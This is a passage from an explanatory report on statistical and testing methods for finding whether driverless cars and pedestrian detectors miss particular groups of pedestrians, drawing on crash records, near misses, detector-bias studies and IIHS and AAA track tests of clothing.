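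Suppose that 8 of the 100 pedestrians a fleet has hit wore orange, against an expected 2. The p-value is about 0.0011, which would be strong evidence of a pattern if somebody had named orange beforehand. But if orange came from a search through 500 features, each with an expected count of 2, chance alone would produce about 500 × 0.0011 = 0.55 results this extreme on average. If the features are independent, there is about a 42% chance of at least one such result, so the finding is not very surprising.

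The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5% risk over 500 features, each feature's p-value must be below 0.0001. Finding nine people in orange would give a p-value of 0.00024 and finding ten would give 0.00005, so the evaluator would need to find ten. Adding all the pairs and triples from the earlier example, about 16,000 tests, would raise the required count only to 12. The required count grows slowly as more combinations are searched, although most triples describe so few people that their expected count is far below 2.

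The correction makes it easy to miss real patterns. If the fleet hits people in orange at four times the expected rate, 100 pedestrian crashes will include the 10 or more needed to pass only about 28% of the time. If the true rate is twice the expected rate, the chance is under 1%, and in the rare cases that pass, the observed rate will be at least five times the expected rate. The patterns a search finds therefore tend to look stronger than they are.

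An evaluator who can tolerate some false leads may prefer to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false leads among the features flagged. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. For a rate of 10% over 500 features, it compares the smallest with 0.0002, the next with 0.0004, and so on in steps of 0.0002. It then flags the feature with the last p-value below its limit, and all the features before it.

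On its own, the orange result would fail, because 0.0011 is above 0.0002. But if six features had p-values of 0.0011 or less, the sixth would fall below its limit of 0.0012 and all six would be flagged. This is reasonable because luck would account for only about 0.55 of the six. However, orange clothing, reflective strips, hard hats and roadworks often go together, so flags for several of them may describe the same road crew rather than separate discoveries.

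The best check is to write down the suspected pattern and wait for new crashes. This involves only one test, so the result needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If the next 100 pedestrian crashes include 6 or more people wearing orange, when 2 would be expected, the p-value is below 2%. If the true rate were four times the expected rate, a count that high would occur about 81% of the time. The evaluator has to define "orange" in advance, because deciding afterwards to count a brown jacket would turn the check back into a search.

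Zhang and Neill did something similar with existing data, searching one half of each of several datasets and then checking the groups they found in the other half. There, the errors for those groups were in the same direction but smaller, as one would expect if chance had helped the groups stand out. For crashes, data collected later are better than a random half, because both halves of an old record would contain the same bad week or faulty map.

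### How many crashes it takes to rule a pattern out

Failing to find a pattern is weak evidence that there isn't one unless the record is large enough to have revealed it. Suppose the evaluator expects 6 people in orange among a fleet's pedestrian crashes and finds exactly 6. If the true rate were double the expected one, the average count would be 12, and a count of 6 or fewer would occur only 4.6% of the time. The evaluator can therefore rule out a doubling with 95% confidence. With 5 expected and 5 found, the figure is 6.7%, which is slightly too high to rule out a doubling at that confidence level.

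If people in orange account for 2% of encounters and nothing else affects the risk, 300 pedestrian crashes are needed to expect 6 that involve them. Fewer are enough if nobody in orange is hit. If E is the expected count and r is the true ratio of crashes to that count, the chance of no crashes is e⁻ʳᴱ. This falls to 5% when r × E is about 3, so the upper limit on the ratio is about 3 ÷ E. The table gives the requirements for a group that makes up 2% of encounters.

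| Ratio to rule out | Pedestrian crashes needed if observed equals expected | Pedestrian crashes needed if none of the victims is in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 38 |
| 2 | 300 | 75 |
| 1.5 | about 850 | 100 |

The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues had 64 crashes of all types, so 300 pedestrian crashes would be nearly five times that total. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag, over probably more than 100 million miles. In 72 of them, somebody else ran into the Waymo. The remaining six are too few for a statistical method to search usefully, though a person can read about them all in an afternoon.

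Crash reports are accumulating faster as fleets grow, but few involve pedestrians. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October. Of the 2026 crashes, 149 involved passenger vehicles, 11 involved heavy trucks and two involved emergency vehicles, leaving at most 24 that could have involved pedestrians, cyclists or anything else.

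How much driving the evaluator needs also depends on the comparison. Waymo's vehicles injured seven pedestrians, compared with 93 expected for human drivers. If people wearing orange make up 2% of encounters, they would account for about 1.9 of the expected 93 injuries. If none of the seven wore orange, the upper limit on Waymo's injury rate for this group would be 3 ÷ 1.9, or about 1.6, times the human rate. The existing record could already be enough to rule out Waymo being twice as dangerous as human drivers to people in orange.

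Seven victims are too few to rule out that the software has trouble with orange. If the vehicles treated all clothing alike, only 0.14 of the seven would be wearing orange on average, so even a count of zero would be consistent with a risk about 21 times as high for people in orange as for everyone else. At Waymo's rate of one injured pedestrian per 39 million miles, it would take about 12 billion miles to record 300 of them. Safer fleets injure fewer people per mile, so it takes longer to learn from their crashes about differences between victims.

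### Software updates and pooled fleets

A fleet's software would change many times over 12 billion miles. Pooling the versions gives the evaluator more crashes to analyze but can hide a fault confined to one version, while testing each version separately can miss a rare fault that they share.

Suppose a fleet hits 25 pedestrians under each of 12 software releases, and 0.5 of each 25 are expected to be wearing orange. If every release hits people in orange at twice the expected rate, the pooled count is about 12 against an expected 6, with a p-value of 2%. Within a single release, the count is about 1 against an expected 0.5, a difference nobody would notice.

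Suppose that eleven releases are sound and one hits people in orange at ten times the expected rate. That release has about 5 such crashes where 0.5 are expected. The p-value is about 0.02%, or 0.2% after a Bonferroni correction for 12 releases. The pooled record has 10 or 11 such crashes where 6 are expected, and the p-value is 4% at best. An evaluator should therefore test both the individual releases and the pooled record, and count all of these tests when correcting for multiple testing. A subgroup scan can do this automatically if the software release is one of its features, because it can select one release, several or all of them.

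Outsiders can't do this with the public file. It has a field for the system version, but in the sample that Palit and colleagues print, Waymo's entry is only "5th Gen", which covers years of updates. Companies have complete records of which release each vehicle was running, and regulators could ask for them.

Software updates also complicate the advice to wait for new crashes. If a suspected pattern doesn't recur, the pattern may have been chance, or an engineer may have fixed the fault without knowing that it affected people in orange. The evaluator could tell which by running recordings of the original encounters through the old and new software.

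Pooling several companies' fleets also raises the number of crashes, but their sensors and software differ more than two releases of one system do. A shared pattern would suggest a cause common to the industry, such as similar training data. The lack of one wouldn't clear any particular company, because a fault in a small fleet would go unnoticed among Waymo's crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* shows how imprecise estimates from the smaller fleets can be. When Jang excluded the dominant operator, automated vehicles in rear-end crashes were still the striking vehicle only 0.143 times as often as the struck one, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.45.

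Partial pooling is a compromise. A statistical model estimates a ratio for each release or company and pulls it towards the average, more strongly where there are few crashes. The estimates are more stable than those from analysing each release or company separately, but the model can obscure a real fault in a rarely used release by pulling its ratio most of the way back to the average.

### Near misses and hard braking

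Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they could make up for the shortage of crash data. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) defines the two usual measures of a near miss. Time-to-collision is the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other arriving there. If a pedestrian leaves a spot on a crossing and a car reaches it 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds.

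*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviews 56 sources and concludes that no single measure is valid everywhere. The simplest form of time-to-collision suits vehicles following one another. Post-encroachment time suits people crossing the road, but it is available only after the encounter is over, so it can be used to search old records but not to trigger emergency braking.

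Near misses are useful only if they provide information about crashes. Guo and colleagues proposed two conditions: near misses and crashes should have similar causes, and where one is frequent the other should be too. Their report, *Task 3-Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010), used data from 100 cars fitted with cameras and sensors and driven by ordinary people. It found that adding near-crashes made estimates of risk more precise but consistently too low, so a factor that still stood out was probably real. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* also supports using near-crashes, specifically those of high and moderate severity. Seacrist (2020) notes the gain in precision too, but raises the possibility that different factors determine which driving errors end in a crash and which in a near miss.

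Hard braking is even easier to record, because it doesn't require measuring the other road user. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia with hard braking by drivers who were using Android Auto. The researchers, most of them at Google, found hard braking on 18 times as many road segments as had reported crashes. At one San Francisco Bay Area freeway merge that had more than 80 crashes in ten years, hard braking was over 70 times as frequent as on the average Californian freeway.

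In both Virginia and California, roads with more hard braking had more crashes, even after adjustment for factors such as road type and ramps. The relationship was much stronger in Virginia, where the model's coefficient was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the model uses natural logarithms, roads with twice as much hard braking had crash rates about 17% higher in Virginia and about 1% higher in California. Both results are statistically significant, but the relationship in California is too weak to help much in predicting crashes.

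These studies concern human drivers, and Li and colleagues compare places rather than people. Counting hard-braking events can also miss a detection fault. A vehicle that detects a person in orange late may brake hard, but one that never detects the person won't brake, so the worst fault could leave people in orange with the fewest hard-braking events. An evaluator would do better to measure how closely the vehicle passed each pedestrian, whether or not it reacted.

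Near-miss counts may understate the problem. If people wearing orange have twice as many near misses as others, and each of their near misses is twice as likely to end in a crash because the vehicle reacts late, they will have four times as many crashes. Near-miss counts would reveal this pattern but understate its size, so they are better for detecting a possible pattern than for estimating how much harm it does.

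Some researchers use extreme value theory to predict the number of crashes from near misses. They fit a curve to the closest encounters and extend it to the point of contact. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 encounters with a post-encroachment time under 1 second, and 100 of those are under half a second. If the count keeps falling tenfold every half second, about 10 encounters would reach zero, which means a collision. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the method's main weakness is its assumption that the data meet the theory's mathematical conditions.

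A clothing fault could easily make that assumption false. In most close encounters, the vehicle has detected the pedestrian and is managing the gap, as in ordinary tight driving. A collision with a person it never detected comes from a different process, so extending the curve for ordinary encounters would not predict it. Fitting a separate curve for people in orange would help if there were enough close encounters with them.

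### Clothing labels from video

Video shows what people wore both in near misses and when nothing happened. Suppose a fleet has recordings of 3,000 near misses with pedestrians, and people in orange make up 2% of comparable encounters, so the expected count is 60. If the labellers find 60, the evaluator can rule out an excess of more than about 24%. With only 300 crashes to study, 6 expected and 6 observed, the evaluator could at best just rule out a doubling.

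The figure of 2% has to come from encounters that went well. Labelling a random sample of 5,000 is enough, since it would include about 100 people in orange and put their share between roughly 1.6% and 2.4%. The sample should match the near misses in place, time of day and light, or road crews will distort the result again. The labellers should not know which clips are near misses, since someone who has just watched a car almost hit a person may look harder for a reason. They can also note other features, such as hats, bags, umbrellas and posture, so that a subgroup scan can search those too.

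A fleet's own logs are an unreliable source of near misses, because software that never detects people wearing orange won't flag close passes with them either. Engineers can search the perception software's errors directly, but they also need a way to find the encounters it missed. People could review random stretches of raw video, but this would take a long time because near misses are rare.

Sensors fixed beside the road offer an independent record. Salah and colleagues favour lidar for measuring near misses from the roadside, where each unit has a range of up to about 100 metres. They also favour it for privacy, because it records people only as anonymous clouds of points. Those points don't show the colour of a jacket, so the site would also need a camera for this test. The same equipment would record human drivers passing the same pedestrians, so the evaluator could check whether those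 drivers also came closer to people in orange.

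## Finding groups of pedestrians the perception system misses

Detection errors are much more common than crashes or near misses. Waymo's vehicles injured seven pedestrians in 271.3 million driverless miles. A pedestrian detector is software that draws a box around each person it recognises in a camera image. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. The average detector missed about 4,600 of the 19,524 adults the researchers had labelled.

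The images also show what people were wearing, including the people the detector found. An evaluator can therefore count how many chances the detector had to miss somebody in orange, which crash records don't reveal. The basic measure is the miss rate:

miss rate = people missed ÷ (people missed + people detected)

A pedestrian counts as detected if the detector's box overlaps enough with a box drawn by hand. The usual rule is that the area the two boxes share must be more than 50% of the total area they cover. Two boxes of the same size reach exactly 50% when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

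Each box also comes with a confidence score, and the evaluator has to choose the minimum score at which a box counts. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested a small version of YOLOv12, a general-purpose object detector. It missed 6% of pedestrians when every box counted and 62% when only boxes scoring at least 0.75 counted. A miss rate therefore means little without its threshold, and a comparison between groups has to use the same threshold for both.

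A slice is a subset of test cases defined by shared attributes, such as pedestrians wearing orange at night. The evaluator looks for weak slices, where the miss rate is well above average.

### Labelling people and searching the labels

In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) start from a list of attributes that includes clothing colour, age, sex, skin colour and whether something partly hides the person. They prefer a list because developers can act on the result, for example by collecting more images of people in dark clothes if a detector misses them.

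For each pedestrian in the test images, the method works as follows:

1. It cuts the person out of the image, discarding people who are too small to make out.
2. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, compares the cut-out with short descriptions, such as one of a person in bright clothes and one of a person in dark clothes. The closer description becomes the label.
3. It records whether the detector found the person.

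This produces a table with one row per pedestrian. A search algorithm called SliceLine then goes through the single attributes and the pairs. Nine attributes with two values each give 18 single slices and 144 pairs. SliceLine ranks them by this score:

score = α × (m − M) ÷ M − (1 − α) × (N − n) ÷ n

Here m is the miss rate in the slice, M is the miss rate for everyone, n is the number of people in the slice and N is the total number of people. The first part of the formula raises the score when the slice's miss rate is high, and the second part lowers it when the slice is small. The setting α sets their balance, and Gannamaneni and colleagues use the default of 0.95.

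That default works poorly for finding a problem with orange clothing. Suppose a detector misses 5% of all pedestrians but 15% of those in orange, who make up 2% of the total. The orange slice scores 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 49 = −0.55, below the whole dataset's score of zero. If people in dark clothes make up 40% of the total and the detector misses 7.5% of them, their slice scores 0.40. Raising α to 0.99 reverses the ranking, with orange at 1.49 and dark clothing at 0.48.

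The default settings also skip any slice with less than 1% of the pedestrians. An evaluator worried about small groups should lower that limit and raise α. More of the top slices will then be flukes, because SliceLine's score doesn't correct for multiple testing. The evaluator has to make that correction separately, as in a search of crash records.

### Correcting for wrong labels

CLIP mislabels some people, which usually makes a weak slice look less weak than it is. Suppose 70% of the people it labels as wearing orange are wearing it, and 99% of the others aren't. The detector misses 12% of the people labelled orange and 5% of the rest.

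Both groups are mixtures. If a is the true miss rate for people in orange and b is the true miss rate for everyone else, then:

0.12 = 0.70a + 0.30b

0.05 = 0.01a + 0.99b

Solving for a gives:

a = (0.12 × 0.99 − 0.05 × 0.30) ÷ (0.70 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.1038 ÷ 0.69 = 15.0%

The miss rate for everyone else, b, is 4.9%, so the true gap is about 10 percentage points. The wrong labels made it look like 7.

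The correction divides the observed gap by 0.69. Less accurate labels make this divisor smaller, so the correction magnifies any error in the observed rates more. If the divisor is zero, the labels carry no information. Gannamaneni and colleagues discard slices where the divisor is close to zero.

They estimate each label's accuracy by checking 60 people by hand. With so few checks, a label that seems to be right 70% of the time could easily be right 58% or 82% of the time. The corrected miss rate for orange would be about 17% in the first case and 14% in the second.

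The calculation also assumes that the detector misses people in orange equally often whether or not CLIP labelled them correctly. This assumption can fail because a person standing in shadow is hard for both programs to recognise. Suppose CLIP labels 1,000 people as orange and 49,000 as not orange. The accuracy figures above imply that 490 of the 49,000 are wearing orange. If the detector misses 30% of those 490, the true miss rate for people in orange is about 21%, but the observed rates could still be 12% and 5%, and the correction would still give 15%. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption doesn't always hold in their experiments. They use it anyway because measuring the dependence for every combination of attributes would take a lot of manual work.

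### What the search found

The researchers first tried the method on 200,000 rows of invented data in which they knew the weak slices. With accurate labels, the search found nearly all of these slices even without the correction. The uncorrected search found only a few when the labels were poor. Combining the results of the corrected and uncorrected searches recovered most of the weak slices, but also wrongly identified some others as weak.

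They then tested an image classifier on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with reliable labels, and checked whether it recognised each picture as showing a person. The top seven weak slices all involved hats. The classifier failed on 69% of women in hats. The estimate based on CLIP's labels was 38%, which the correction raised to 61%. For people in hats without beards, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69% compared with a true figure of 51%. The classifier often labelled these pictures "artifact", probably because it focused on the hat. Clothing can evidently affect whether an image model recognises a person, although classifying portraits is a different task from finding pedestrians in a street.

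Finally, they tested three models on images from roads and railways. For each model, at least one of the five weakest slices included dark clothing.

| Images | Miss rate for everyone | Slice with dark clothing | Corrected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k (US roads) | 5.7% | Dark clothing, image not blurry | 21% |
| Cityscapes (mostly German cities) | 1.5% | Dark clothing, dark skin | 9% |
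| RailSem19 (railways) | 64% | Dark clothing, dark skin | 88% |

Human drivers also have trouble seeing people in dark clothes at night, so this would be an ordinary pattern even if the figures were exact. The figures are also unreliable. In the US images, CLIP's label "not blurry" was right only 48% of the time and "blurry" 71% of the time, so the correction divides by 0.19, which multiplies the gap between sharp and blurry people by about five. All five of the weakest slices in those images include "not blurry". It would be strange for a detector to miss sharp images of people more often than blurry ones, so the correction may have created much of this pattern.

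The railway results have a similar problem. The weakest slice is young people with dark skin, with a reported miss rate of 100%. But performance reportedly drops by 46 points from an average miss rate of 64%, which implies that the correction gave an impossible miss rate of about 110%.

None of this tests orange clothing, because CLIP sorted clothing only into bright and dark. It also did that badly. It recognised about 30% of the people in bright clothes in the US images and about 23% in Cityscapes. Of the people it labelled as wearing dark clothes, about a quarter in the US images and a third in Cityscapes were wearing something bright, so some people in the "dark clothing" slices may have been wearing orange. A test for orange would need human annotators to label the clothing, or at least to check many more than 60 labels.

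### Searching without a list of attributes

SliceLine can only find weaknesses tied to attributes that someone has listed. Other methods use a model to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and then look for clusters of images with many errors. A person or another model then has to work out what the images in each cluster have in common.

Such groups can be hard to find. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Domino, a well-known clustering method, on the celebrity photographs. Its top slice was too broad to suggest a cause, since it contained 64% of the classifier's errors, and one of its descriptions was "a photo of the vocalist person". Another method, SVM-FD, did better, describing its slice as "a photo of a person wearing a hat", but that slice overlapped only slightly with the hat slices that had the highest error rates.

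Researchers often test such methods by planting a weakness in a model. For example, they train it on images in which each kind of object nearly always appears against the same background, so that the model fails when the background changes. They then take the ten images that the method ranks highest for a weakness and calculate the share that belong to it, which is called precision at 10.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) links each image to its nearest neighbours and searches for a set of images with many errors and many links inside the set. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes descriptions of possible failures, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. A second model scores how well each object fits each description, and the method keeps the descriptions for which errors become more common as the fit improves.

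Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark from real mistakes made by four object detectors. Three experts had sorted these mistakes into 21 groups. The table gives precision at 10 on this benchmark and on two collections of planted weaknesses, dcbench and NICO++.

| Method | Approach | Planted, dcbench | Planted, NICO++ | Real detector mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Clusters | 36–53% | 24–27% | – |
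| Yu and colleagues | Clusters | 47–61% | – | – |
| FACTS | Clusters | – | 56–62% | 28% |
| HiBug2 | Attribute labels | – | – | 63% |
| GH-ESD | Written descriptions | – | 64–69% | 73% |

The results for FACTS suggest that a method that finds planted weaknesses may not do as well on real ones. Part of its drop in performance could be due to how Zhang and colleagues adapted it. FACTS was designed to find weaknesses in models that classify whole images, so the adapted version counted an image as an error if the detector got any object in it wrong.

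Even 73% may be optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues replaced every detector mistake outside the experts' groups with the correct answer to make scoring cleaner. A real detector also makes scattered mistakes that belong to no group, and a method has to avoid treating them as a pattern.

Precision at 10 doesn't measure how many weaknesses a method misses, so Zhang and colleagues measured that separately. GH-ESD produced 102 descriptions, which covered 90% of the experts' groups, and 74% of the descriptions were relevant to at least one group. HiBug2 produced 3,666 label combinations, which covered 71% of the groups, and 36% of the combinations were relevant. A language model judged the relevance, so these figures are approximate.

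Most of GH-ESD's success came from failure descriptions that the language model could suggest without seeing the images. Those descriptions alone had a precision of 62%, compared with 21% for descriptions derived from the images. The method therefore seems best at finding weaknesses that a well-informed person might have guessed. A language model might well suggest high-visibility clothing, since the IIHS has published a test of it, but it would be less likely to suggest a weakness that nobody has written about.

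Language models can also help evaluators choose which images to inspect. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026), a language model proposed risky conditions, such as night, glare and pedestrians hidden by vehicles, and an engineer turned them into rules for ranking 1,000 street images. Of the 200 highest-ranked images, 98.5% met at least one of the conditions and contained a pedestrian that the detector had missed, compared with 34% of 200 images chosen at random.

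The comparison makes the ranking look better than it is, because only 366 of the 1,000 images met any of the conditions. A random sample would average about 37% at most, even if the detector had missed somebody in every one of those 366. A more useful part of Hüger's proposal is to report the amount of evidence for each slice. For example, only two of the 1,000 images met the rule for night, so the test provides almost no evidence about darkness. An evaluator who reports no weakness for people in orange should likewise say how many of them were in the images.

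### Age, sex and skin tone

*Bias Behind the Wheel* is the best-known study of which pedestrians detectors miss. It first circulated in 2023 as *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, and the press reported it as evidence that driverless cars could be more dangerous to people with dark skin. The revised text no longer supports that claim. On average, the eight detectors missed a slightly higher share of light-skinned pedestrians (30.15%) than of dark-skinned ones (29.71%).

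The revised paper doesn't explain why the finding changed, but the average may depend heavily on which detectors were tested. Three of the four general object detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points, and these differences were statistically significant. Three of the four detectors designed for pedestrians missed dark-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, though none of those differences was significant. The average gap is small partly because these differences cancel out, so replacing one or two detectors could have changed it.

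The sample is also fairly small. Li and colleagues tested skin tone only on the US images, with 789 dark-skinned and 2,724 light-skinned pedestrians. For one detector with a miss rate near 30%, the margin of error on the gap between the two groups is about 3.6 percentage points either way. The revised results are good evidence against a large average gap but not against a gap of two or three points in a particular detector.

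Gannamaneni and colleagues seem to contradict this, because the five weakest slices in Cityscapes all consisted of people with dark skin. But their labels are doubtful, since the hand checks found that 45% of the people CLIP had labeled dark-skinned did not have dark skin. Their slice of dark-skinned people also contains 997 pedestrians, or 13% of the total, whereas Li and colleagues saw so few dark-skinned people in images from the same dataset that they did not label skin tone there. Li and colleagues' result is more trustworthy on this point because it uses labels made by people.

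The age gap is much larger and more consistent. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. All eight detectors missed children significantly more often overall, and the gap was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The data included only 591 children, but the gap remained when the researchers reduced the number of adults to a fifth of the original.

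The more accurate detectors missed fewer children, but they missed children at a higher rate relative to adults. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate in the study, missed 5% of adults and 26% of children, about five times the adult rate. PRNet, one of the least accurate, missed 45% of adults and 61% of children, about 1.4 times the adult rate. An evaluator who compared only the percentage-point gaps would think the two detectors were about equally unfair to children.

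Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. Comparing detection rates for children and adults who appear the same height in the image would show how much of the gap is due to size. If size explains all of it, the detector detects small figures poorly in general, and engineers would have to fix that instead of adding pictures of children to the training data.

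The average gap between women and men was 1.2 percentage points and not significant. It was almost zero by day, but at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. The nighttime gap was significant for six of the eight detectors. The study doesn't establish a cause. Differences in height or clothing could contribute, but the researchers did not label clothing.

Clothing colour would be at least as easy to label as age. Two people labelled each pedestrian independently, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers have published their data and labels, so anyone could label clothing the same way.

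### Pose and hidden legs

If a detector appears to be worse at spotting pedestrians who wear orange, the cause could be their poses. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The images came with labels for the positions of 17 points on each body, such as knees and wrists, and whether each point was visible. The researchers used these labels to work out each person's pose.

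The table gives the average differences when only boxes with a confidence score of at least 0.25 are counted. The overall miss rate at that threshold was 22.5%.

| Comparison | Extra misses (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden, compared with visible | 21.1 |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden, compared with visible | 12.2 |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden, compared with visible | 4.7 |
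| Legs together, compared with legs apart or bent | 6.8 |
| Arms straight, compared with an arm bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side, compared with from behind | 6.3 |
| Seen from the side, compared with from the front | 3.0 |

The side-view result is worrying because people crossing in front of a vehicle usually appear from the side. All the differences kept the same direction when the researchers excluded small figures, so distance from the camera doesn't explain them.

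Road workers often stand behind barriers or cones that hide their legs. Suppose 60% of people in orange and 35% of everyone else have their legs hidden. If the detector's miss rate is 21 percentage points higher for people with hidden legs, it would miss people in orange about 5 points more often even if colour had no effect. The evaluator can check for this by comparing people in orange whose legs are hidden with other people whose legs are hidden. With enough images, the evaluator can also match people on pose, size, light and background, but changing only a simulated pedestrian's clothing would isolate the effect of colour more directly.

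### From a missed detection to a crash

A miss rate describes one detector's performance on single images, but most driverless vehicles combine several sensors. If a camera misses 15% of people in orange, lidar misses 5% of them and the two fail independently, both miss only 0.75%. Lidar measures shape, so a fault linked to colour might well affect only the camera. But a parked van or barrier that hides a pedestrian's legs affects both sensors, so both could miss much more than 0.75% of people in orange who stand behind barriers.

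Tracking also matters, because a vehicle takes many images of each person. Suppose a detector misses 15% of people in orange in each image, and the vehicle takes ten images in a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a given person in all ten is less than one in 100 million. But the detector could instead miss the same 15% of people every time, which could kill people, whereas independent misses at the same rate are almost harmless. A jacket stays the same colour from one image to the next, so misses caused by clothing are likely to repeat. An evaluator with video should therefore measure how long each person goes undetected.

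Whether a miss is dangerous also depends on the planner and on where the pedestrian is. Missing somebody on a distant pavement may make no difference to the vehicle's path, but it counts the same in the miss rate as missing somebody stepping off the kerb. The rule for matching boxes can also mislead, because a box that overlaps the pedestrian by 45% counts as a miss even though a vehicle might still brake for it. Hüger therefore recommends judging how relevant a slice is to safety in the context of the whole system and its other safeguards.

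The largest gap in this evidence is that the studies did not test the detectors used in robotaxis. They tested models that anyone can download, apart from a railway model trained by an industrial partner. Several of the models are years old, and a vehicle whose whole perception system missed a quarter of adults could hardly operate on public roads. Companies train their own detectors on their own images, which may include more or fewer people in orange. A weakness in a public detector shows that such a fault is possible and gives companies a reason to check their own detectors for it.

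A company can use its own detector, video and sensor data to search for groups of pedestrians that the detector misses more often. It can also follow each miss through tracking and planning to see whether the vehicle would have braked. Outsiders don't have that access, so they have to test the behaviour of the whole vehicle.

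## Track and simulation tests that change only the clothing

In a paired track test of clothing, an evaluator runs a vehicle towards a dummy in a green jacket, then resets everything and repeats the run with only the jacket changed to orange. In traffic, people in orange often differ from other pedestrians in where they stand, how they stand and what is behind them. The track test removes those differences because the evaluator chooses the clothes and keeps everything else the same. If the vehicle repeatedly stops for the dummy in green but hits it in orange, the change of jacket is the cause.

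Two runs are never perfectly alike, so evaluators repeat the comparison and average the differences:

effect of orange = average of (result in orange − result in green)

The result can be whether the vehicle collided (1 or 0), its speed at impact, or the distance at which it began to brake. The average applies only to the conditions on the track. How often a fleet hits people wearing orange also depends on how often those conditions occur in traffic.

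### The IIHS test

The IIHS finding about high-visibility clothes comes from a test of this kind. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester in darkness. All three have automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, which is a driver assistance feature. Earlier research had found no reduction in pedestrian crashes from such systems on unlit roads in the dark.

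Each car approached a crossing at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed from the near or the far side. Without braking, the car would hit it. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- all black
- black with a retroreflective running jacket
- black with retroreflective strips, 3 cm wide, on the limbs and joints
- all white

The crossing had 0, 10 or 20 lux of added light. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux. Two directions, four outfits and three light levels made 24 combinations, all tested with low beams. Two more combinations used high beams, with the dummy in black on an unlit road.

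The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 trials, the Mazda in 88% of 59 and the Subaru in 2% of 53. These totals are a poor guide to the effect of clothing, because the Honda and the Mazda also hit the dummy when it wore plain black or white. A more useful measure is how much each car slowed before impact, as a percentage of its speed when braking began. A reduction of 100% means the car stopped in time. The table shows the Mazda's average reductions on low beams.

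| Outfit | 0 lux | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| White | about 34% | about 34% | about 34% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strips had the clearest effect. The outfits in the first and last rows differ only in the strips, and at every light level, adding them stopped the Mazda from braking. The jacket helped on the unlit road, but at 20 lux the Mazda slowed less for the jacket than for plain black. An evaluator who tested only in the dark would have missed this.

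On the unlit road with low beams, the Honda didn't slow for any outfit, so those runs can't show whether clothing matters. At 10 or 20 lux, it slowed for the black outfit and the white one, but never for the jacket or the strips. The Subaru stopped in time in every trial but one, when the dummy wore strips at 10 lux, and even then it slowed by more than 80%, according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. A production car could therefore cope with all four outfits, but because the Subaru stopped in nearly every trial, its results would not reveal small differences between them.

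Kidd and Spivey ran each combination up to three times but stopped early if the car clearly failed or clearly succeeded twice in a row, so most combinations had only two runs. That is very few, since a system that fails in one run out of five would still succeed twice in a row 64% of the time. The result for the strips is firmer because it recurred from both directions and at all three light levels, or about a dozen runs per car. Kidd and Spivey reported averages without significance tests.

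Kidd and Spivey don't know why the strips had this effect. They suggest that the systems may have detected the strips on black clothing as separate pieces instead of one human form. Road workers wear strips on bright fluorescent fabric, which might keep the body's outline visible, but they left that question to later research. Their study also doesn't show whether hue matters, because none of the outfits was orange or any other hue.

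### A later test with road workers' clothing

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) addresses the question about road workers. AAA, a US motorists' organisation, tested a dummy in its standard non-reflective clothes and in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material, which meet the highest US class for high-visibility clothing. Each of four cars with driver-assistance braking approached at 40 km/h while the dummy crossed at walking pace, by day and at night with low beams and no street lighting.

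Each car made five runs in each combination of light and clothing. The testers repeated any run in which the car's speed was off by more than 1.6 km/h or the dummy strayed more than 10 cm from its path. The table shows how many times out of five each car avoided the dummy.

| Car | Day, standard | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
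| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

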